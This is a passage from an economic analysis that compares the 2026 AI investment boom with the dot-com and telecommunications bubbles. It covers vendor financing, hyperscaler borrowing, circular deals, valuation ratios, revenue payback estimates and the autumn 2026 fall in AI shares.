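4. Distress. Insiders sell and some borrowers struggle, but prices have not yet collapsed.
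5. Revulsion. Lenders refuse to lend against the asset, and owners rush to sell.

Quinn and Turner, the historians who studied the bicycle boom, compare a bubble to a fire. In their "bubble triangle", marketability (how easily people can trade the asset) is the oxygen, money and credit are the fuel, and speculation is the heat. A new technology or a government policy provides the spark. The bubble ends when one of the three elements runs short, for example because interest rates rise, lenders become fearful or no new speculators arrive. Quinn and Turner argue that bubbles do the most harm when banks finance them. Investors bought dot-com shares mostly with their own money, and the recession of 2001 was mild, whereas banks financed the American housing bubble, and its collapse caused a global crisis.

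These accounts are better at explaining how much harm a wrong belief does than why people held it. Lenders expect repayment, so a wave of bad loans usually involves a bad forecast too.

### How a supplier can pay for its own sales

Vendor financing combines the forecast and the loan in one deal. Suppose a supplier makes equipment for $25 and sells it for $100, and the customer either pays with its own money or borrows the full price from the supplier.

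| | Customer pays with its own money | Customer borrows from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Profit the supplier reports | $75 | $75 |
| Change in the supplier's cash | +$75 | −$25 |
| Supplier's total profit if the customer then fails | $75 | −$25 |

In the second case, the supplier lends the customer $100, gets the same $100 back as payment, and spends $25 making the equipment. It reports a profit of $75 but has gained no cash. If the customer fails and the equipment is worthless, the supplier must write off the $100 loan, which turns the $75 profit into a $25 loss. If it can resell the equipment for $20, it loses $5.

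The supplier's shareholders can lose much more. If they value the company at 20 times its profit and expect the same sale every year, the sale adds $1,500 to its market value, all of which can disappear if the customer fails.

Vendor financing also distorts the evidence of demand. Investors treat a supplier's sales as a sign that customers want the equipment, but some customers may be buying only because the supplier is financing the purchase. The risk is greatest when customers have no other way to pay. Carmakers routinely lend to their customers without much trouble because drivers can repay the loans from their wages.

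### The telecommunications bust

By September 2000, Lucent, once the equipment division of AT&T, had promised its customers up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees. Its Canadian rival Nortel had promised roughly $3 billion. Many of the borrowers were new telephone and internet companies with little revenue.

Lucent agreed to lend as much as $2 billion to one of its customers, Winstar, which provided wireless internet connections to offices. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not need so that Lucent could meet its quarterly sales targets. In spring 2001 Lucent refused to lend more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy that April, owing Lucent more than $700 million. Another company bought most of Winstar's business for $42.5 million. The court made Lucent give back $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before it failed.

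Lucent set aside more than $2 billion for bad debts in its 2001 financial year. Losing the customers hurt it even more, as its annual revenue fell from about $21 billion in 2001 to $8.5 billion in 2003. Nortel survived the bust but was much weaker, and it went bankrupt in 2009.

The network companies owed far larger sums. Global Crossing had forecast internet traffic fairly well, but it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, and the old shareholders got nothing. WorldCom filed in July, owing about $41 billion. It was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Most of WorldCom's bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar, in new bonds and shares. Fraud had hidden the company's condition, so misjudged demand only partly explains the bondholders' losses.

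As lenders withdrew, equipment orders collapsed. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that American telecommunications companies' capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002.

These failures came too late to have started the dot-com crash. Winstar went bankrupt 13 months after the Nasdaq's peak, and WorldCom 28 months after it. They help explain why prices kept falling for two more years. Bankrupt customers stopped ordering, and their suppliers' profits disappeared.

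### How AI companies borrow

The hyperscalers paid for the first years of the AI boom mainly from their own cash. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, summarises what the US Federal Reserve found in its November 2026 review of financial stability. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in the whole of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of the bonds sold by investment-grade companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. ("Investment-grade" means that rating agencies consider default unlikely.)

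The Bank of England's figure is much lower because it counts only hyperscalers' bonds and compares them with a wider market. The Bank expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of the investment-grade total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

The table's bond sales and cash flow figures come from Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (2026) and two articles by CFi, a Chinese financial news site. One CFi article is *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建* (2026), and the other covers Microsoft's bonds and cash flow. The ratings come from The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026).

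| Company | Bonds sold in 2026 | Free cash flow in recent results | Rating from S&P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | −$35 billion | AA |
| Alphabet | $45 billion | −$9.1 billion | AA+ |
| Microsoft | $25 billion | +$18.6 billion | AAA |
| Meta | $25 billion | Negative | AA− |
| Oracle | $25 billion | −$5.4 billion | BBB |

Oracle's financial year starts in June, so its figure does not cover the same months as the others. Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion between July and September, but it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment.

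Oracle has the weakest credit rating of the five, two steps above junk. On 8 October the yearly cost of insuring $100 of its debt against default reached a record $2.61. A month earlier, Oracle had tried to delay payments on a data centre in New Mexico by telling the developer that events beyond its control had intervened.

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is a "neocloud", a newer and smaller cloud company that specialises in AI. According to Capacity (2026), it is one of several neoclouds that Nvidia has backed and that often borrow against their Nvidia chips. In September 2025 Nvidia also agreed to buy, until April 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion.

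In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave made $838 million before depreciation, by its own measure, which was enough to pay the $311 million it owed in interest. Depreciation uses no cash, but it took up much of those earnings and helped reduce operating profit to $52 million. That is less than the interest, which looks like Ponzi finance. Whether CoreWeave fits Minsky's definition of speculative or Ponzi finance therefore depends on how soon it must replace its chips.

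### Promises that do not count as debt

Companies also take on obligations that do not appear among their recorded debts. A typical data-centre deal works like this:

1. An investment firm and a hyperscaler set up a separate company, which the investment firm mostly owns.
2. The hyperscaler promises to rent the data centre.
3. The separate company borrows against the promised rent and builds it.
4. The hyperscaler adds the lease to its recorded liabilities only when the building comes into use.

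Meta used a deal of this kind for Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports that the investment firm Blue Owl owned 80% of the venture. Meta's first lease lasts only four years. Meta must compensate the investors, up to a limit, if it leaves and the site has lost too much value.

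Chipmakers give similar guarantees. Suppose one promises a lender that chips costing $100 will still be worth $40 after three years. If the chips then sell for $10, the chipmaker owes $30. It would probably have to pay during a glut, when its own sales were falling too.

Three central banks have tried to add up these promises:

| Institution | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Future leases, guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts at seven companies | More than $3 trillion |
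| European Central Bank (ECB) | Off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, including Anthropic | More than $4 trillion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' leases, purchases, guarantees and backup credit, plus debt already issued | Slightly more than $4 trillion |

The first two totals come from Lichtenberg and the third from EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The totals overlap, so adding them would count many contracts more than once. For comparison, the recorded debt of seven large technology companies was a little over $800 billion in mid-2026. The promises are less alarming than a loan of the same size because the companies will get computing in return, but they will still have to pay for it if demand falls short.

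A take-or-pay contract obliges a customer to pay for an agreed amount even if it uses less. Model developers have made some of the largest commitments, including Anthropic's $800 billion. Bahure's *The economics of the AI boom* puts OpenAI's promises to suppliers at about $1.15 trillion over ten years, including $350 billion to the chip designer Broadcom, $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. OpenAI had raised more than $170 billion by selling shares, partly to its own suppliers. Spending all of that on computing would cover only 15% of what it has promised.

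Some announced plans are not binding contracts. OpenAI abandoned an expansion of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, in March 2026. Even a contract that nobody can cancel is worth only what the customer can pay. If OpenAI could not pay Oracle, Oracle would still owe the money it had borrowed to build for OpenAI.

### Circular deals and the official warnings

In a circular deal, a chipmaker or cloud company invests in a customer that promises to buy its chips or computing. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023 in its October 2026 Global Financial Stability Report. A summary of the report, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), puts the financing at about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. That is about 68 cents of financing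 for each dollar of promised revenue.

If a model developer runs short of money, its suppliers lose sales and their investments in the developer lose value at the same time. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that the IMF calls this "wrong-way risk". The companies receiving the investment owe about $320 billion of the debt, and a handful of them account for most of the financing and commitments.

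Circular deals also make demand harder to judge. The ECB warned that they "inflate the expected revenues" of the companies involved, because a supplier's financing creates some of the demand that the supplier reports. Alphabet and Amazon have also recorded income from increases in the value of their Anthropic shares. This income reflects investors' valuation of Anthropic, and the two companies could record losses if its share price falls.

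Officials became more worried during 2026. In January *Financing the AI boom* (2026), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, said that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". In April the IMF said that the effect of circular financing on stability "appears modest currently". According to Quartz (2026), the BIS was warning by June that companies often disclosed the terms poorly and might pledge the same asset to several lenders.

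In October the IMF named a fall in AI-related assets as one of three main risks to markets. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", but found that recent market swings had spread little from one market to another and that the British financial system had coped well. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned that month that complex financing could make it harder to see who would bear the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

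These institutions are supposed to look for risks, and they can warn of a crash without predicting one. Their counts of debts and contracts are stronger evidence than their comparisons with past crises. The counts show how losses could spread, but not how likely AI demand is to fall short of expectations.

### Whether profitable companies make the debt safe

The usual defence of the AI boom is that its sponsors are much richer than those of the telecommunications boom. Marciniak contrasts profitable technology companies with the heavily indebted newcomers that laid fibre. CFi reports that the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since late 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. Few lenders would object to $1.13 of new debt for each extra dollar of earnings. Amazon could also have closed its third-quarter cash gap by spending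 45% less on property and equipment, whereas Winstar had no comparable choice.

The debt also lasts a long time. Rijo (2026) notes in *AI's debt bill* that Meta has sold bonds due in 2065 and Alphabet has sold a 100-year bond. In Minsky's terms, this reduces the danger that lenders will refuse to renew a loan in a bad year. Slok (2026) adds that pension funds and insurers, which supply much of the money, can wait longer than banks, whose depositors may want their cash back at any time. Slok's example is a data centre with a useful life of 20 years, but the chips inside it may last only three to six.

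Investing in a customer can be sound too. A customer that sells shares to its supplier owes no interest or repayment on that money, so it is less likely to go bankrupt if profits come late. The supplier takes more risk, because shareholders are paid last if the customer fails. That risk depends largely on whether the customer has paying customers of its own. Anthropic brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, which makes it a much better risk than Winstar was. According to Bahure, OpenAI was still heading for a loss of about $14 billion that year.

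The growth of debt in 2026 has nonetheless weakened the defence considerably. The largest companies no longer all pay for AI out of current cash flow, since Microsoft was the only one of the four biggest spenders with positive free cash flow in the autumn. They can still cut future projects, but they have already signed many of the leases and purchase contracts. The safest companies are also tied to weaker ones, such as Oracle, the neoclouds and the model developers, which are more likely to run out of money first.

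Banks are involved as well, though it is unclear how much they could lose. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and others involved in AI financing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Much of that may be lending to companies that could easily repay it. The ECB judged in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that euro-area banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI asset prices, but could suffer through their links with investment funds and other lenders.

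The hyperscalers are unlikely to fail as WorldCom did, but the case for their debt increasingly depends on a forecast. CFi reports projections that their combined free cash flow will fall to −$200 billion in 2027 and then recover, while their earnings before interest, tax and depreciation grow by 30% a year until 2029. At that rate, earnings would grow 2.2-fold in three years. At 15% a year, they would grow only 1.5-fold, and the companies would have to borrow more or build less.

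## Prices, profits, spending and adoption in the two booms

The hyperscalers' earnings can grow that fast only if people will pay enough for AI. The internet boom gives a rough standard for judging the prices investors have paid so far.

The table compares the two booms near their peaks. The internet figures are for 1999 or 2000 unless the row covers a longer period. Most of the AI price ratios come from The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not*, written in the first half of 2026, and Ren and Reinicke's *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* (2026). South's *Is Nvidia the Next Cisco?* (2026) gives Nvidia's ratio after the autumn fall in AI shares.

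| Measure | Internet boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Price-earnings ratio of the leading supplier | Cisco: over 200 | Nvidia: under 50 in January 2026, 13 in late November |
| Forward price-earnings ratio of technology shares | About 50 | About 30 in early 2026 |
| Long-run price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 | 44 | 38 to 40 in early 2026 |
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | About 27% | 36% to 40% |
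| Yearly profit of the leading supplier | Cisco: about $2.5 billion | Nvidia: over $120 billion |
| Yearly capital expenditure | US telecommunications companies: $121 billion, or 1.2% of US output | Four hyperscalers: about $730 billion, or 2.3% of US output |
| New share listings | 446 in 1999, many by companies without profits | Few by model developers, but Anthropic's alone offered about $61 billion of shares |
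| Revenue growth over a year | Amazon: 68% | Nvidia's data-centre business: 110% |
| Users after about four years | Internet: 70 million | ChatGPT: 1 billion a month |

### Share prices and profits

Investors paid much less for each dollar of Nvidia's profit than they had paid for Cisco's. Cisco's price-to-earnings ratio and Nvidia's January ratio are comparable because both use profit from the previous twelve months. The Next Web also gives Nvidia a forward ratio of about 41, but that figure is probably not a forward ratio, because dividing a market value of $5 trillion by the past year's $120 billion of profit gives almost the same number.

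The valuation of the S&P 500 as a whole looked closer to its level in 2000. Robert Shiller's long-run ratio divides the index by its average profit over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. The ratio stood at 38 to 40, a level it had exceeded only around the dot-com peak in 155 years of data. But the ratio is higher when profits have grown quickly, because the average includes the smaller profits of earlier years. If a company's price is 25 times its latest annual profit and that profit has grown by 10% a year for ten years, its long-run ratio is 37. At 3% growth it would be 28. Some of the resemblance to 2000 may therefore reflect fast profit growth.

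The ten largest companies made up a larger share of the index than in 2000. This concentration affects how much damage a burst would do more than how likely one is. If companies worth 40% of the index lose half their value and the rest stay level, the index falls by 20%. If those companies make up 27% of the index, it falls by 13.5%. Heavy concentration can also last a long time. Paul Marsh of London Business School told Ren and Reinicke that railroads made up 63% of the American stock market's value in 1900, compared with 37% for technology at the end of 2024.

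### Spending and new listings

In January 2026, Ren and Reinicke reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would probably spend about $440 billion on capital projects over the next year. By October, the four companies' own forecasts for 2026 totaled $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calculated in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that the total for 2026 could reach $828 billion with SpaceX included.

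The shares of output in the table assume US output of about $10.3 trillion in 2000 and $32 trillion in 2026. These shares make the AI boom look almost twice as large as the telecommunications boom, but the hyperscalers build all over the world. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) cites estimates that about half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. If about half of the hyperscalers' spending is there too, it comes to about 1.1% of US output, slightly less than telecommunications companies spent in 2000. That figure excludes Oracle, SpaceX and the neoclouds. Both booms were much smaller than the British railway boom, in which spending was 7% of output in 1847.

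Much of the AI hardware comes from abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues found that the 2025 surge in technology investment added less to American growth than the amount spent, because imports don't count as American output. For the same reason, if the $730 billion of spending suddenly stopped, the direct loss to the American economy would be smaller than that figure, and more of the harm would fall on chip-producing economies such as Taiwan and South Korea.

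Internet companies raised money from the public early, often before they had much revenue, while AI developers have mostly raised it privately. Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At the middle of that range, the shares would bring in $61 billion. That is six times as much as internet companies and their owners raised in February 2000, their busiest month, before adjusting for inflation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

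AI companies such as Anthropic are far more substantial than most of the dot-coms were. At its peak, eToys was worth about 257 times its yearly revenue. Anthropic's value of about $1.5 trillion was 22 times its yearly revenue, assuming sales continued at their July-to-September rate. Justifying even that valuation would take either many more years of growth or very high profit margins. Private funding also delays the evidence of trouble, since a private company's value can stay the same on paper until it next needs money.

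### Revenue and users

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company returned to an operating loss, of $567 million, partly because it had to rent expensive computing at short notice. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next.

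OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) puts its operating loss at about $10.9 billion and says that revenue from business customers had doubled since the previous quarter. By the end of September, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. It was still at that level two months later, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

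Two flat months don't show that demand has peaked, especially after price cuts. But even fast sales growth was never strong protection against a crash in share prices. Amazon's sales grew by 68% in 2000 while its shares were collapsing, and Greenwood and colleagues found that sales growth did not distinguish the American price run-ups that ended in a crash from those that didn't.

User numbers are even weaker evidence about share prices. City AM's *Why the AI boom can’t be compared to the dotcom bubble* takes its comparison of ChatGPT with the early internet from Redpoint, a venture capital firm that gains if investors stay confident. In the 1990s most new internet users had to buy a computer and pay for a connection. ChatGPT's users already had both, and many could try it for free. OpenAI's revenue, including payments from businesses, is only about $50 a year per monthly user.

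Redpoint's capacity figures are more relevant. Customers had committed to more than 90% of new data-centre capacity before construction began, whereas most fibre was unused at the dot-com peak. This difference matters, but customers may not use all the capacity they have committed to rent.

### How much revenue the spending requires

A rough calculation shows how much customers would have to pay for one year of hyperscaler spending to be worthwhile:

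1. Take $730 billion, the middle of the four companies' forecasts for 2026, and assume that all of it is for AI.
2. Assume that the equipment earns money for five years. Recovering the cost alone takes $146 billion a year.
3. Add a return of 10% a year on the money not yet recovered. Five equal yearly payments would then have to be 730 × 0.10 / (1 − 1 / 1.10^5), or about $193 billion.
4. Assume that electricity, staff and other running costs take 30% of revenue. The revenue needed is 193 / 0.70, or about $275 billion a year.

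OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have combined revenue of about $90 billion in 2026. Anthropic took in $33.3 billion in the first nine months, and the estimate assumes another $20 billion in the fourth quarter. For OpenAI, it assumes about $6 billion in the first quarter, $7 billion in the second, the reported $10 billion in the third and $12.5 billion in the fourth. On these assumptions, the hyperscalers need about three times as much revenue as the two leading developers will take in.

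The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Revenue needed each year | Multiple of $90 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $275 billion | 3.1 |
| Equipment earns money for only three years | $419 billion | 4.7 |
| Running costs take 50% of revenue | $385 billion | 4.3 |
| Investors accept a return of 5% | $241 billion | 2.7 |
| 65% of the spending lasts six years and 35% lasts 20 years | $199 billion | 2.2 |
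| Only two-thirds of the spending is for AI | $183 billion | 2.0 |
| Both of the last two changes | $132 billion | 1.5 |

The longer lifetimes are based on Alphabet's account of its spending. Alphabet spent about 65% on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. The two-thirds figure is also plausible. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter, and Amazon also spends heavily on warehouses and delivery.

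The $90 billion understates total AI revenue because it leaves out what the hyperscalers earn from their own AI products and from other customers. They rarely report this revenue separately. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud services in the third quarter, but that includes ordinary storage and web hosting. If 40% of it was for AI, AI spending at that rate would be about $269 billion a year, almost enough for the starting case.

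But some of that money comes from investors rather than people who use AI. OpenAI's costs in the third quarter were about $21 billion, more than twice its revenue, so investors paid for much of its computing. Customers' spending is therefore above $90 billion and probably well below $269 billion.

Carpinelli and colleagues were more optimistic in January 2026, estimating that new data centres could soon produce services worth about as much as the investment in them so far. Their estimate relied on the prices and high utilisation of the time, and the average price of a token has since fallen by more than half. The estimate also counted everything the data centres would sell, regardless of where the money came from.

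Comparing equipment bought in 2026 with revenue earned in 2026 is harsh, since much of the equipment had barely been used. If the two developers' revenue doubled twice, it would reach $360 billion in 2028. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would take its revenue from $184 billion a year to about $360 billion. But the revenue required is growing too. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. On the starting assumptions, that spending would require another $377 billion of revenue a year, bringing the total for the two years' equipment to about $652 billion a year.

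### What customers get for their money

Revenue can keep growing at this pace only if AI is worth its price to the businesses that buy it. The most quoted evidence that it isn't comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by a group at the MIT Media Lab, which claimed that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. The group reviewed about 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected survey answers from 153 managers at conferences. The sample was not random, and the group counted a project as a success only if it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

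The 95% is also misleading as a failure rate for pilots, because most of the organisations it counts had never run one. About 60% of the organisations had considered an AI tool designed for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use. On those figures, one in four organisations that ran a pilot succeeded.

A larger survey had less dramatic but still disappointing results. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit. That share had not risen, even though the models had improved and spending on them had multiplied. The answers are managers' own judgements, and "any effect" may be tiny. Only about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in December 2026, although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

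OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is better evidence than surveys that some customers find AI valuable, since businesses seldom keep paying more for something useless. The revenue and the survey results are compatible if a minority of heavy users, such as software companies, supplies most of the revenue. Future growth would then depend on whether other industries find equally valuable uses. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) notes that businesses have often needed longer than expected to develop the skills and products that make full use of a new technology. A successful technology can therefore be slow to produce returns, but today's chips may be outdated in five years, before those returns arrive.

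### Scientific publishing before and during each boom

Chelikavada and Bennett (2025), in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*, looked for similarities between the two booms in scientific publishing. They reasoned that new technologies often begin in research, so changes in how scientists work might give an early warning of a bubble. They started with influential papers, such as a 1994 paper on the World Wide Web and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most generative AI. They then collected up to 200 papers that cited each one, followed the citations of those papers, and mapped which authors cited which others in 1994–2001 and 2017–2024.

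Groups of researchers who often cited one another tended to shrink during the internet years, while the whole network became more tightly connected. During the AI years, these groups grew, collaboration increased sharply and the network became more spread out.

Chelikavada and Bennett also trained a program to recognise the build-up and burst of the dot-com bubble from data on new listings and expected share-price volatility. When they applied it to the AI years, it labelled 2023 as a burst, although AI shares did not collapse that year. They concluded that the dot-com patterns do not apply to AI, which could be a new kind of bubble or no bubble.

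The study is weak evidence for either possibility. It has only eight yearly observations from each era, and scientific publishing changed greatly between them. With only one known bubble to learn from, the program could not separate the features of bubbles from the features of the 1990s. Chelikavada and Bennett suggest that 1,964 AI-era scientists who resembled the most influential internet researchers may be an early sign of hype. But those scientists make up 0.7% of the scientists in the AI network. Chelikavada and Bennett defined the influential group as the top 1% of internet-era authors, so a similar share is unsurprising.

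### Why profitable leaders can still be overpriced

Shares in a profitable company can still cost far too much, as Cisco's shareholders found after 2000. Nvidia at 13 times earnings is much safer in that respect than Cisco was at over 200. Cisco's ratio could fall by nine-tenths without any bad news about its business, while Nvidia's has much less room to fall. The greater danger is that profits will shrink. According to The Next Web, John Higgins of Capital Economics distinguishes a "stock bubble", in which prices outrun profits, from a "fundamental bubble", in which the profits are unsustainable. A share that costs $130 and earns $10 has a ratio of 13. If profit falls by 60%, as Lucent's revenue did after 2001, the share is worth only $52 at the same ratio.

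Nvidia's profits depend heavily on the spending in the payback calculation. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, and South notes that three direct customers supplied 36% of its total revenue. Nvidia expected no fall in revenue and forecast a total of $130 billion for the following quarter. But that forecast reflects customers' orders and doesn't show whether the equipment will pay for itself.

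The hyperscalers are still very profitable. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But the four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow had fallen 70% in a year, to $62 billion. Their wealth protects their lenders better than it protects Nvidia's shareholders, because the quickest way for a hyperscaler to save cash is to order fewer chips.

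## What the fall in AI shares in 2026 shows about causes

Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value in the autumn of 2026, while its customers were still ordering more chips. The explanations of the dot-com crash imply different things about a fall like this, so the events of 2026 can help distinguish between them.

### From the June sell-off to 4 December

The first warning came after a long run of record share prices. On 4 June shares in the chip designer Broadcom fell more than 12.5% because its forecast of demand for AI chips disappointed investors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed amid tech pullback* (2026). Shares in most other industries rose that day. On 5 June a strong jobs report made investors expect higher interest rates, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 4.2% and the S&P 500 2.6%. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips slide* (2026) reports that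 Ohsung Kwon, a strategist at the bank Wells Fargo, told Reuters the cause was "positioning rather than fundamentals". He meant that investors had already bought too many chip shares, and he did not expect the boom in them to end.

Chip shares fell again on 23 June. South Korea's main index lost nearly 10%, and the American memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk each lost more than 10% during the day. One strategist called the fall "a downdraft, not a crash". Micron was still up 277% for the year and Sandisk 735%, according to ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026).

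That was right about Nvidia for more than three months. Its shares reached a record on 6 October, when the company was worth almost $6 trillion. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that by 20 November they had fallen 47.5%, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%. Nvidia's shares would then have to rise by 90% to regain their record.

Anthropic went public near the end of the fall in AI shares, in the largest initial public offering ever. It charged $83 a share, more than it had first proposed, and raised about $68 billion if it sold every share on offer. Trading began on Thursday 19 November, and the price soon reached a high of $115.10. It closed the next day at $88.91, 7% above the offer price but 23% below the high. That day Nvidia fell 14%, the Nasdaq 5.3% and the S&P 500 3.7%.

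AI shares then recovered some of their losses. On 1 December the Nasdaq closed at 24,800, and the technology analyst Luke Lango said in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) that "sellers are running out of ammunition". Three days later Nvidia fell 7.8% and the Nasdaq 2.4%, to 24,187. The Nasdaq ended that week almost 10% below its level on 4 June, so an investor who sold just before the first big fall missed the autumn record but still did better than one who held on.

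### The order in which the bad news arrived

Commentators offered many reasons for the fall, and most of them became public after it had begun.

| Proposed cause | When investors could have known |
|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | From June |
| Doubts about the return on AI spending | Throughout the year, and widely by October |
| Tighter credit for AI companies | By early October |
| Votes against data centres | 3 November |
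| The scandal around Nvidia's chief executive | By 8 November |
| An inquiry into Nvidia's accounting | 20 November |
| OpenAI's revenue shortfall | By 4 December |

On 28 October, Khanna (2026) wrote in *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* that shares in Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had been falling for about a month, and that the selling had spread to chipmakers and cloud companies. Khanna blamed doubts about whether AI revenue could justify spending that increasingly relied on debt and circular deals. No vote on the data centres had yet taken place, and Nvidia's chief executive was still in his job.

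Much of the fall came before 20 November. Nvidia fell 14% that day, so by the previous evening it must already have been about 39% below its record. By then the Nasdaq had lost about 13%. Neither the accounting inquiry, which Reuters reported that Friday, nor the drop in Anthropic's shares can explain those earlier losses.

### Interest rates and credit

Higher interest rates fit the June sell-off well, since the fall on 5 June followed the jobs report, but they fit the fall on 4 December badly. That day's jobs report was weak, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell to about 5%. Shares in several housebuilders rose, as expected when borrowing gets cheaper, but AI shares dropped. KTBB's *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell.

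A rough calculation suggests that rates explain little of Nvidia's loss. The company made $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), or $261 billion a year at that rate. Nvidia was worth about 23 times that at its record and about 12 times on 20 November. The calculation assumes that all the profit goes to shareholders and that the bakery formula, 1 / (r − g), applies. If investors required 10% a year at the record, they were expecting profits to grow by about 5.7% a year forever. For the ratio to fall to 12 with the same growth forecast, they would have had to require about 14%.

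An increase of four percentage points is very large when a ten-year government bond yields 5%. In December investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate by only a quarter of a point. They may have begun to demand a much higher return for the risk of holding AI shares, but in that case something other than the Federal Reserve had frightened them. Or they may instead have cut their forecast of Nvidia's long-run growth from 5.7% to about 1.7% a year.

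Credit for AI companies is a better candidate, because lenders were nervous early. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt hit a record on 8 October, two days after Nvidia's shares did. Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026), an opinion article from 23 October, cites as evidence of a bubble that investors, bond traders and insurers were already acting to protect themselves. But lenders may have been responding to the same doubts about revenue as shareholders were, so their early worry does not show that credit was the original cause.

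### Votes against data centres

In the November elections, voters backed limits on data centres in nearly every local ballot on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. Fewer new data centres would mean fewer sales for Nvidia, so the votes were a good reason to expect slower growth.

Local votes against new data centres are a less convincing reason for the fall in the shares of companies that rent out computing. If towns block new data centres, the owners of existing ones face less competition and may be able to charge more. CoreWeave's shares still fell heavily, although the votes could also obstruct its plans to expand. Local politics could hardly have caused Nvidia to lose almost half its value, because the company can sell to the rest of the world.

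### Nvidia's own troubles

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in mid-November. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) describes reports of alleged personal misconduct. President Trump called for Huang's return on 22 November, and the board reinstated him the next day. Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Nvidia said its independent directors would complete their investigation, and it set up a committee to oversee export controls.

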